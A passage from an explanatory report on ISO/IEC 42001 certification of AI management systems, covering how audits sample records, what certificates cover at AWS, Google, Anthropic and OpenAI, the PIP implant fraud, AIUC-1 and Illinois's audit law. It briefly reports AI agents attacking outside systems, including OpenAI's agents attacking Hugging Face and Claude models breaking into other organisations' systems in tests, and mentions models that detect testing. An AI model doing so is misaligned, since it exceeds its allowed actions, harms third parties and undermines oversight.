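- the result, with its date and the exact model version;
- the approval, which should be dated after the result;
- evidence that the person who ran the test was competent to do so;
- for any model that fell short, the head of safety's reasons and what happened next.

If one model had refused 98.7% of the 2,000 dangerous requests, answering 26, and gone on sale without the required approval, the auditor would report a nonconformity, the standard's term for an unmet requirement. A second developer might set its pass mark at 90%, release a model that refuses 91% and have all its records in order. That model would answer 180 of the requests, but the auditor would have nothing to report under this control because the developer did what it said it would do.

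The auditor can still question a pass mark of 90%. If the second developer rated any help with chemical weapons as intolerable in its own risk assessment, the auditor can ask why the pass mark contradicts that rating. A law or a customer's contract might also require a higher pass mark. But if the policy, risk assessment and test criteria all allow a 10% failure rate, ISO/IEC 42001 contains no stricter limit for the auditor to cite.

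### Who may issue a certificate

ISO and the IEC write the standard but do not certify anybody. A developer hires a certification body, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent to do the work. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes how this worked for its own certificate in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. Schellman Compliance audited AWS, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body, accredited Schellman. ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose members' countries recognise one another's accredited certificates.

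A certificate issued without accreditation may still have value, but no accreditation body has checked the firm that issued it. The accreditation also has to cover ISO/IEC 42001 itself, since a firm may have long experience certifying information security but none certifying AI management. Schellman advertises in its *ISO Certificate Directory* that it was the first body ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

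ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. The rules cover competence, impartiality, confidentiality and complaint handling, and they bar the people who audit a client from deciding whether it gets the certificate. Schellman says it works to this standard and has appointed an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements those rules with additional requirements for bodies that certify organisations under 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO (2025) expects both certification bodies and the accreditation bodies that assess them to use it. The catalogue entry for the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (BSI, 2025), describes AI management certification as a new market and gives this as a reason for specific competence criteria.

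Under the final draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in January 2025, auditors need to know AI terminology, tools and methods, the relevant law, and the client's products and line of business. The people who plan the audit and those who review its report need most of the same knowledge. No one person needs all of it, because the team can pool its expertise. The team's knowledge should fit the client's technical area, which could be a kind of AI, such as image recognition, or an application, such as healthcare.

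Under the draft, however, the certification body decides how deep this knowledge must be. An accreditation body can challenge a low standard, but two certification bodies could reasonably disagree about how much an auditor must understand about, for example, a model that can detect when it is being tested.

The draft has strict rules on conflicts of interest. A certification body can't advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also can't carry out their internal audits, and the draft explicitly bans doing so under another name, such as "assessment". Auditors may point out possible improvements but may not recommend particular solutions. These rules would have prevented the kind of conflict that Arthur Andersen had at Enron. They don't address the audit fee, which the client still pays to a firm it has chosen.

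The draft also requires a certification body to carry insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue. The insurance covers harm caused by the body's own failings in certification. ISO/IEC says it is not product liability cover, so it does not pay for injuries caused by a client's model.

Auditors under commercial pressure may also be tempted to save time. An annex sets out how to calculate audit time, starting from the number of people who work on the client's AI systems at any point in their life cycle and then adjusting for other factors. Headcount is a sensible starting point when auditors mostly interview people and read their records. It is less clearly a good measure of what can go wrong at a frontier developer, where a few hundred people may be responsible for a model that millions use, so the adjustments have to account for the model's reach.

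AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic obtained their first certificates between November 2024 and January 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Their auditors followed the general rules and any requirements set by their accreditation bodies. Those audits may have been good, but the certificates don't show that the auditors applied safeguards introduced later.

### From application to renewal

The developer first has to run its management system long enough to produce records. It also has to audit itself and have its management review the results. It then applies to a certification body, which checks the proposed scope, works out the audit time and assembles a team.

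The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mostly read documents: the scope, the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability and the internal audit reports. They check whether the client is ready for stage 2 and use what they learn to plan it. If a developer's scope includes an agent that runs code but its impact assessment covers only its chatbot, the auditors would probably point out the gap in stage 1.

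In stage 2, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview staff, watch some of the work and follow individual cases through the records, as in the release test example. They can't look at everything, so they take samples.

Auditors who check only a sample of records can easily miss rare problems. Suppose a developer released 40 model versions in a year and the auditors pick five at random. If staff skipped the safety test for 20 of the 40, the auditors have a 98% chance of picking at least one of them. The chance falls to 43% if staff skipped the test for four versions, and to 12.5% if they skipped it for one. An experienced auditor will do better by choosing releases that look rushed, but a clean result still doesn't show that every record was in order.

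Some certification bodies warn about the limits of sampling on their certificates. EY CertifyPoint (2024) did so on an ISO/IEC 27001 information security certificate that Google makes available. It wrote that, because of these limits, the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. Auditors sample in the same way for ISO/IEC 42001.

Auditors classify nonconformities as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, as when a developer has never carried out an impact assessment. A single missing signature would normally be minor. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity and dealt with its cause. For a minor one, it only has to accept the client's plan for doing so. If the body can't confirm the correction of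 a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

The certificate then lasts for three years. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, a page about the company's certificates for products such as Agentforce and Slack AI, describes the usual pattern of an audit every year and a renewal audit at the end. The yearly audits, called surveillance audits, are shorter than the initial audit and cover only part of the system each time, though auditors always review some subjects, such as earlier nonconformities and the client's internal audits. The certification body can also make a special visit, for instance when a client wants to extend the certificate's scope. If the client stops meeting the requirements, the body can suspend or withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

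Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that AWS passed the audit in November 2025 with no findings. Patil does not mention how long the auditors spent or what they sampled, so an outsider can't tell how hard the audit was to pass.

Yearly surveillance audits suit the parts of an organisation that change slowly, such as its governance, but a developer may replace a model and its filters several times between audits.

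### How to read a certificate

A certificate is a short document, with most of the important information in a few lines. One example is the certificate that the certification body A-LIGN (2025) issued in October 2025 to Automation Anywhere, which sells office automation software.

| Line | On this certificate | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Automation Anywhere, Inc. | Whether this is the company that provides the product |
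| Issuer | A-LIGN Compliance and Security, Inc. | Whether somebody has accredited the issuer for 42001 |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | That it isn't a certificate for information security |
| Number | AIMS-AU-102125 | Whether the issuer's directory shows it as valid |
| Date of decision | 21 October 2025 | Whether the three years have run out |
| Statement of applicability | Listed on the certificate | Whether the company will show it to customers |
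| Scope | AI-based automation products and services for customers | Whether the product in question is included |

The scope statement deserves the most attention. In it, A-LIGN includes Automation Anywhere's own models and the outside language models it uses through services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The certificate covers how Automation Anywhere manages its use of the outside models, not the models themselves. Automation Anywhere does not control how OpenAI or Google trains a model, so A-LIGN's auditors had no reason to visit either company.

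AWS tells customers that its certification does not automatically extend to them, although it may make it easier for them to obtain their own. According to AWS's guide to the standard, customers have to define a scope, put controls in place and show an auditor that they meet the requirements.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system around a product, though companies often write that the product itself "is certified". ISO/IEC notes that a product certification scheme can use a 42001 certificate, but such a scheme follows a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. A company that wants to put a mark of conformity on an AI product has to follow further rules.

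### Which frontier developers hold one

Three large developers state on their own pages that they hold certificates.

| | Announced | What the company says it covers | What that leaves out or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | November 2024 | Four AWS services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | AI elsewhere in Amazon, unless AWS has since added it |
| Google | December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Google's other products; its research on new models |
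| Anthropic | January 2025 | Its "AI management system" | Which products and models, and whether training counts |

The AWS scope is the easiest to interpret because it names services. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, Q Business is an assistant for companies, Textract reads documents, and Transcribe turns speech into text. AWS refers customers to the certificate for the full list.

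Google first announced accredited certification for its cloud business (Manfra, 2024). Google Cloud's list of covered products now includes the Gemini app, which members of the public use. The list names only products and doesn't mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, so readers would have to check the scope statement to learn whether auditors examined how Google trains and tests a new model. Google Cloud directs readers to the IAF's public database for the certificate.

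Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, with the same issuer and accreditation body as AWS. The announcement does not quote the scope and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. Anthropic also lists ISO/IEC 42001 on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and directs users of consumer products to a separate page. The certificate may still cover the free version of Claude, but members of the public should check before relying on it. So should anyone interested in the models that only Anthropic's staff use, which matter a great deal in its risk reports.

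Registry dates can also confuse readers. *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, is dated 21 October 2025, nine months after the company's announcement. The association says this is when it first listed Anthropic, so the date is little help in working out when the certificate expires. If the three years began around the time of the announcement, Anthropic will need a renewal audit by about January 2028.

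It is less clear whether OpenAI holds a certificate. Under the heading "Our accreditations", OpenAI writes that it "maintains an ISO/IEC 42001:2023 AI Management System" for its consumer and business products and its models. It describes itself as an AI producer, a term that in the standard includes companies that develop and test AI. If an accredited body has certified a system with this scope, the certificate is broader than those of AWS or Google appear to be. But OpenAI uses different wording for ISO/IEC 27001 on the same page, where it writes that it maintains "certifications". A company can follow a standard and say so without hiring an outside auditor, which ISO calls a declaration.

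OpenAI's other pages don't show whether it holds a 42001 certificate. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists which business products its information security and privacy audits cover, but has no column for 42001. In late 2026 its *Trust Portal* listed product certifications under four other ISO standards, but not 42001. OpenAI may well hold a certificate that these pages omit. A customer who needs one should ask for the issuer and the certificate number, and can look up other developers in the IAF's database in the same way.

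### The case for the standard

Adopters mostly recommend ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to make good practice routine. Oracle, which has a certificate and helped develop the standard, argues that governing AI requires a repeatable system that keeps up with changes in technology, regulation and risk, rather than improvised checklists. Anthropic describes its certificate as independent validation that it has a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, with established roles and responsibilities.

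Making a named person responsible is probably the most practical benefit. One person required to report every quarter on the training-data filters that Anthropic misconfigured would at least have had an occasion to look at them. But this is no guarantee, since Anthropic already held its certificate when the gap in its classifiers opened in May 2025.

Documented decisions make it harder to lower a standard quietly. Suppose the first developer in the refusal example cuts its pass mark from 99% to 95% a week before a release. ISO/IEC 42001 does not forbid this, but the old and new versions of the procedure should both be on file, with the date of the change and the name of whoever approved it. The next auditor can then ask that person why. Without those records, the company might believe a year later that the pass mark had always been 95%.

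A company that wants to keep its certificate must also let auditors in every year, whereas METR and Apollo come only by invitation. The company can give up the certificate, but customers may notice, particularly if their contracts require one. AWS presents the outside audit mainly as a benefit to customers, who gain some assurance about the company's commitment to responsible AI without having to audit it themselves.

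The companies that make this case have an interest in it because certificates help them sell to cautious customers. Anthropic's announcement includes no comparison of how often things went wrong before and after certification, which would be the most persuasive evidence.

Even so, a working management system would help the technical reviewers who check safety claims. They could read the record of a training decision, the name of the person who approved it and that week's test results, so they would depend much less on what people remember.

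## How far a certificate supports a claim about behaviour

Most customers never see those records. They see a certificate or a badge on a company's website and have to decide how much it tells them about the product, and certification bodies don't always help. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a page advertising the firm's audits, tells companies that a certificate demonstrates their commitment to safe, responsible and ethical AI. It also makes the narrower claim that the management system meets the standard's requirements. Auditors can check those requirements, but a company can be sincerely committed to safety and still release a dangerous model. CyberSaint sells compliance software, but its page *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* says more directly that the standard governs how an organisation manages AI, not the safety of any individual model.

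### From the certificate to the model

A customer who concludes from a certificate that a model will refuse dangerous requests makes six assumptions. Auditors examine some of them closely and others hardly at all.

| What has to be true | What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does about it |
|---|---|
| The management system meets the standard, and its scope includes this model | Examines this directly |
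| Staff follow the procedures | Interviews people and checks a sample of records |
| The procedures include tests for dangerous answers | Checks that the company has chosen tests and pass marks, but the company decides what to test |
| The tests measure what they claim to measure | Can ask for the company's reasons, but has no duty to rerun a test or regrade the answers |
| Customers get the system that took the test | Can check version records and approvals, but has no duty to compare them with what the servers run |
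| The system behaves in use as it did in the test | Can check that the company monitors use and handles incidents, but doesn't study the model's behaviour |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a customer gives each of the six assumptions in the table an 80% chance of being true, provided that the ones above it are true. The chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If a good audit then makes the customer 99% sure that the management system meets the standard, 99% sure that staff follow it and 95% sure that it includes the right tests, the chance rises to about 48%. Even a perfect audit of those three matters could not raise it above about 51%, because nobody has checked whether the tests are any good, whether customers get the tested system or whether it behaves the same way in use.

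The 48% is the chance that every step in the customer's reasoning from the certificate to the model holds. This differs from the chance that the model is safe, because a model may refuse dangerous requests even if its developer tested it badly.

An unusually expert auditor might go further than the standard requires and ask, for instance, why a harness had recorded 50 blank answers as refusals. The developer would then fix the bug. But the certificate would be the same if the auditor had never asked, so customers can't give the developer credit for the fix.

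### Four sentences a company might publish

Suppose a developer wants to cite its certificate on its website. The certificate is current, was issued by an accredited body, and includes the developer's chatbot in its scope.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate supports the claim "We have an AI risk process." This is very close to what the auditors examined, and few outsiders could check it for themselves. The only caveat is that a company can have a risk process and use it to accept a large risk.

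A certificate does not quite support the claim "We test every model for dangerous answers before release." If the developer has adopted the standard's control on verification and validation, the auditors should have looked for a testing procedure and perhaps checked the records of a few releases, but they are unlikely to have checked every release. The developer could instead write that its procedure requires the test and that its auditors found no exceptions in the releases they sampled, if both are true.

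A certificate provides almost no support for a claim such as "our model refuses 99.5% of dangerous requests". An auditor may have seen that figure in a test report and confirmed that the right person approved it, but the report would have looked much the same if the test harness had discarded unfinished recipes or the grader had missed half of the harmful answers. The certificate makes it more likely that the developer kept the records needed to recompute the figure, so a sceptical customer should ask for those.

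No evidence could show the claim "Our model is safe" to be false, because the developer hasn't specified which harm, which users or how often. Printing it next to an ISO/IEC 42001 badge would mislead many readers, even if the badge were genuine, because they would assume that somebody had tested the model. The developer should instead write that an accredited body has certified the management system under which the model is developed.

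### What older standards did for the companies that adopted them

These gaps would matter less if certified companies turned out to behave better. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence on this, but researchers have spent much longer studying two older standards with the same basic structure, ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management.

Directly comparing certified and uncertified companies overstates the effect of certification, because well-run companies are more likely to apply and would probably have had satisfied customers and few accidents anyway. The better studies therefore match each certified company with a similar uncertified one and compare how the two change over time.

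Some of the results are favourable. Corbett and colleagues (2005), in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, followed all listed American manufacturers that adopted the predecessor of ISO 9001, using financial data from 1987 to 1997. Within three years of certification, the manufacturers had much higher productivity and returns on assets than expected from the performance of matched firms.

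*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. The study also covered workplace injuries, which makes it more relevant to safety than a study of profits. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

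*The economic value of accredited management systems certification* (Li, Moffat and Kneller, 2026), a much larger British study, is less encouraging about the short run. It linked company accounts to a national database of certificates and included 34,583 firms certified to ISO 9001 and 14,060 certified to ISO 14001, with many firms holding both. Certified firms had higher revenue and more revenue per worker, but they were also larger, older and better established than the average British firm.

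To separate the effect of certification from these differences, Li and colleagues compared changes at newly certified firms with changes at similar uncertified firms. If revenue grew by 10% at a certified firm and 8% at an uncertified one, they would attribute the extra two percentage points to the certificate. The average effects on recent adopters' revenue and productivity were small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Productivity rose measurably in construction, but the certified construction firms were already following a different trend before certification, so some of that rise may have had another cause.

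Li and colleagues give reasonable explanations for why they might have missed a real benefit. Firms usually change their practices over the 12 to 24 months before they receive a certificate, so a comparison around the date of issue starts too late. Many of the large early adopters also got their certificates before the data begin. UKAS, the British accreditation body, published the study. It has an interest in the value of accredited certificates and would presumably have preferred a different result, which makes the absence of a clear short-run benefit more credible.

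Firms that held certificates before Brexit and the COVID-19 pandemic maintained higher revenue than uncertified firms through both, and in several analyses higher productivity. The advantage was greatest among small and medium-sized firms, shrank at the worst of the pandemic and then returned. Li and colleagues suggest that written routines help protect firms with little money or management to spare. This is plausible, but firms that have renewed their certificates for years may be more likely to survive a crisis anyway.

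Almost all of this evidence is about business performance. Li and colleagues measured revenue and productivity even for the environmental standard, so their results can't show whether certified firms polluted less. Knowing that ISO 9001 firms sell more does very little to help a customer judge whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent.

The research is more useful for explaining why some firms certify without changing very much. In a 2012 survey by the International Accreditation Forum that Li and colleagues cite, 47% of respondents said they had sought certification to improve their operations, 32% because customers required it and 13% to satisfy regulators. Firms that mainly want a marketing badge may do only the minimum. Researchers have documented both "ceremonial" adoption, in which little changed, and committed adoption that led to measurable improvements.

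A company that does the minimum to get certified receives the same certificate as one that uses its management system seriously. AI companies have customers who ask for certificates, and some of these companies will be tempted to do the minimum. A buyer could ask the developer for an example of a release it delayed, or a setting it changed, because of its management system. A company that uses the system seriously should be able to give one.

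### The certified maker of fraudulent breast implants

A notorious failure of this kind of certification involved silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell them in Europe, PIP needed the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European requirements. For a device like this, a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a government, first had to approve the manufacturer's quality system. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

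TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified the implants' design, which specified a gel supplied by Nusil. By then PIP had been using a different, unapproved gel in many of its implants for more than a year. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. French courts later convicted its managers of fraud.

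According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*, a ruling by France's highest civil court (Cour de cassation, 2023), PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but had not falsified its Nusil records. TÜV's auditors inspected the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Anyone who had compared the gel purchases in PIP's records with the number of implants made would have seen that something was badly wrong.

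The auditors also announced their visits in advance. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence concluded that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the unapproved gel only after hearing that an audit was coming. A call to Nusil about its deliveries would also have exposed the fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on it in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. The German courts had found that TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and never inspected business records or had the devices examined. This is hard to reconcile with the French finding about the purchasing department, but both accounts reflect badly on the audits.

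The Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect a manufacturer's business records. However, if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who use the device. National law determines whether those people can get compensation for the body's failures.

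French courts took years to settle that question, and they disagreed along the way:

- In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary liable.
- In 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared them. As Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, it thought they had met their obligations as a certification body.
- In 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned that decision and sent the case to Paris.
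- In May 2021 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held both companies liable for a limited period because of failures in how they had supervised PIP's quality system.
- In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld a similar finding of fault in a separate case with thousands of claimants. It sent the question of compensation to another court, because the lower court had made the companies answer for a period before the fraud began.
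- On 29 January 2026 the Toulon court ordered final damages for 371 women. The news agency EFE, citing their lawyer, put the awards at €6,000 to €47,000 each and reported that he expected more such decisions over the next two years.

TÜV Rheinland argued in its defence that matching gel purchases to implants was complicated, and that auditors who work from samples would attempt it only if they already suspected something. It also argued that, until late 2009, PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers'. The Cour de cassation rejected the argument about purchases and didn't need to decide the one about ruptures. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer later told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the Paris decision contradicted both the Court of Justice and a ruling by the appeal court in Versailles.

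In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second ruling on the same day in May, the Cour de cassation described how the subsidiary's auditors had noticed large and repeated departures from the approved quality system, including in how PIP sterilised its products and handled complaints. It said the auditors played these down, recommended that PIP keep its certification, and over time grew closer to the company they were supposed to check.

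PIP is a single case, known because it went so badly, so it can't show how often certification fails. The French judgments also rest on rules for medical devices, so someone harmed by an AI product can't assume that a court would treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier the same way. But the case is a useful warning because TÜV Rheinland had more authority to investigate than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor usually has. European law required it to examine the product's design and allowed it to visit unannounced and order tests.

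Comparing the messages a model handled with those its safety filter screened is much like comparing implants with gel. This check would have exposed the gap in screening on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Nobody would have been hiding the evidence, because the gap was an accident.

### Did developers with incidents in 2026 hold certificates?

Anthropic held ISO/IEC 42001 certification throughout the eleven months that its classifiers had a gap. If its certification body kept to the usual yearly schedule, auditors would have visited at least once during that time.

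This shows that a certified developer can have a serious gap in its safeguards for a long time, but not that the auditors did poor work. The contractors' platforms may have been outside the certificate's scope. Even if they were inside it, auditors who sampled the company's activities could easily have examined others instead. The same uncertainty applies to the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, because a scope that covers commercial products may leave out pre-release experiments.

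A more favourable reading is that Anthropic, once it had found the gap, responded much as the standard's clause on corrective action would require. A careful company might have done the same without a certificate, though.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI holds a certificate, so an outsider can't tell whether the attack happened within a certified activity.

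Comparing incident counts at certified and uncertified developers wouldn't help much either. There are too few frontier developers to compare, and a company that searches its records for incidents will report more of them than a company that doesn't. Developers would give customers more information by publishing the scope of their certificates and, for each incident, whether the next audit recorded a nonconformity. If an incident fell within the scope and the auditors never discussed it, customers would have good reason to doubt the audit.

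### Schemes that look at the product

Companies that want to show more than good management have other options.

| Scheme | Who writes the requirements | What the assessors examine | Who earns money from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of ISO and the IEC | How an organisation manages its AI | Certification bodies and consultants |
| SOC 2 | The AICPA, the American professional body for accountants | A service company's controls over its information systems | Accounting firms |
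| AIUC-1 | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up | An AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC and the auditors it approves |
| Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 | Whoever owns the particular scheme | A named product | Certification bodies and testing laboratories |

SOC 2 is the most familiar of these to American business customers. An accountant examines a company's controls, such as who can reach customer data, and writes a report on them. The more thorough version, Type 2, covers a period of months and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, so a customer learns much more from it than from a one-page certificate. It could help show who was able to switch off a safety filter. But it doesn't cover risks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The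 AICPA has proposed changes to the criteria, with comments open until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. KPMG expects the new version to cover AI.

AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025, is meant to fill that gap. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, from security to effects on society. Auditors collect evidence every year, and AIUC tests the agent itself every quarter. These tests address some of what an ISO/IEC 42001 audit leaves out, because testers attack the actual product and record what it does. Sensiba, an auditing firm with provisional approval to carry out AIUC-1 audits, adds that AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

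Even with quarterly testing, if a company replaces its model the day after a test, customers could use the new one for nearly three months before the next test. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also found that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves each company to decide what to certify, with which tools and data. A company can meet some controls on safety and society with documents alone, so a customer worried about dangerous advice would need to ask what testing, if any, lay behind those controls.

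The larger problem is that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. No outside accreditation body oversees it, whereas one does oversee the bodies that issue accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

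AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because they would have to pay for the losses if they certified bad agents. This is a better incentive than most auditors have, but it works only for losses that the insurance covers. For example, AIUC may have to pay if an agent leaks a client's data, but the policy may not apply if the agent helps a stranger hurt somebody. An insurer can also collect premiums for years before a rare disaster happens, so it may not notice in time that its tests are too easy.

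AIUC-1 has influential supporters, several of which have a stake in its success. Schellman, the first approved auditor, says that AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. The Cloud Security Alliance now lets certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its registry. KPMG announced that one of its AI systems had passed and that it would join the consortium that helps shape the standard. Companies help to write ISO standards too, so their involvement isn't improper, but ISO, unlike AIUC, doesn't test or insure companies.

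The AICPA and AIUC have also announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. Desai calls it a promising step, and her firm, Schellman, is well placed to sell both services. The offering would appeal to customers because it combines an accountant's view of the company's controls with a technical test of its agent. It would not remove AIUC's conflicts of interest unless it changed who runs the tests and who issues the certificate.

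Product certification is closest to what most people imagine a certificate to be. ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for the bodies that certify products. It doesn't specify what a product has to do, so someone else has to write the requirements and the tests. A scheme for chatbots might require a specific version, with its production filters on, to refuse at least 99% of a secret set of dangerous requests written by an independent laboratory. The certificate would name that version and lapse when the developer changed it.

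A certificate based on testing the product would support a claim about refusals far better than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It would also be much harder to maintain, since a developer may change its model or filters many times a year and would have to pay for a new test each time. If the scheme's owner relaxed the rules to reduce this burden, the certificate could describe a version of the product that is no longer in use.

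PIP also had a kind of product certificate, because TÜV Rheinland had examined and approved a design that specified Nusil gel. PIP then sold women implants filled with a different gel. To detect a similar substitution, a certifier of AI models would have to obtain the model as an ordinary customer would, without warning the developer, and test it, which TÜV Rheinland never did with PIP's implants.

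## What laws and agreements require

The breast implant maker PIP hired TÜV Rheinland because European law required outside approval before it could sell its implants. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires developers of frontier AI models to hire anyone to check their models. Lawmakers have begun to change this, but their requirements range from a full yearly audit to a paragraph in a published policy.

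| Rule | Who it applies to | Outside check | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A yearly independent audit | January 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A description of how they use third parties | January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Verifiers that want the state's recognition | None required | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | None required, but auditors must register | January 2029 |
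| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Independent tests of the most capable models | Published July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that sell such systems | An assessment, which most may do themselves | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House accord | Companies that signed it | Outside auditors or evaluators | September 2026 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use hiring algorithms | A yearly bias audit | Enforced since July 2023 |

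### A yearly audit in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the independent audits it requires start a year later. California and New York have similar frontier AI laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

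Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning, and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with an equally capable model must publish some basic facts about it but doesn't need an auditor.

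The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased weights, and models the company uses internally.

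The developer decides most of what the framework contains, so the auditor can mostly hold the developer only to promises it chose to make, as under ISO/IEC 42001. But the framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models, so the developer can't limit the audit to a few products. The public can also read a version of the report.

Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Since the audit covers compliance with the whole section, an auditor who read this literally would have to check whether the developer's risk report was true. That would mean testing the report's inferences, as METR does with Anthropic's reports, and also recomputing the figures behind them. Another auditor might only confirm that somebody reviews public statements before the company makes them. The Act doesn't specify how thorough the check must be. It also exempts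 reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake might not count as a violation.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI, and must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, though, and can switch auditors the next year. The polluting plants in Gujarat had the same power over their auditors before they lost it in the trial there.

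Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require them to read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act does not expressly mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor may have to argue for them. Its whistleblower section protects safety staff who tell the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a serious danger, but it does not list auditors among the recipients. An employee who reports a rigged test to the auditor may therefore have less protection than one who reports it to the attorney general, unless another law applies.

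The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature.

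Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Act entitles state officials only to the redacted version. It also doesn't expressly allow the auditor to tell readers that a redaction affects a conclusion, a right METR has under its agreement with Anthropic. Because the developer may impose confidentiality requirements, an auditor would do well to negotiate that right before starting work.

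A developer that skips the audit, makes a forbidden statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. Only the attorney general can sue. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a bad report may matter more. The penalty for breaking a framework also gives developers a reason to write a vague one. Auditors could counter this by reporting that a promise is too vague to check, since the Act lets them recommend improvements.

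### Promises to use outside evaluators

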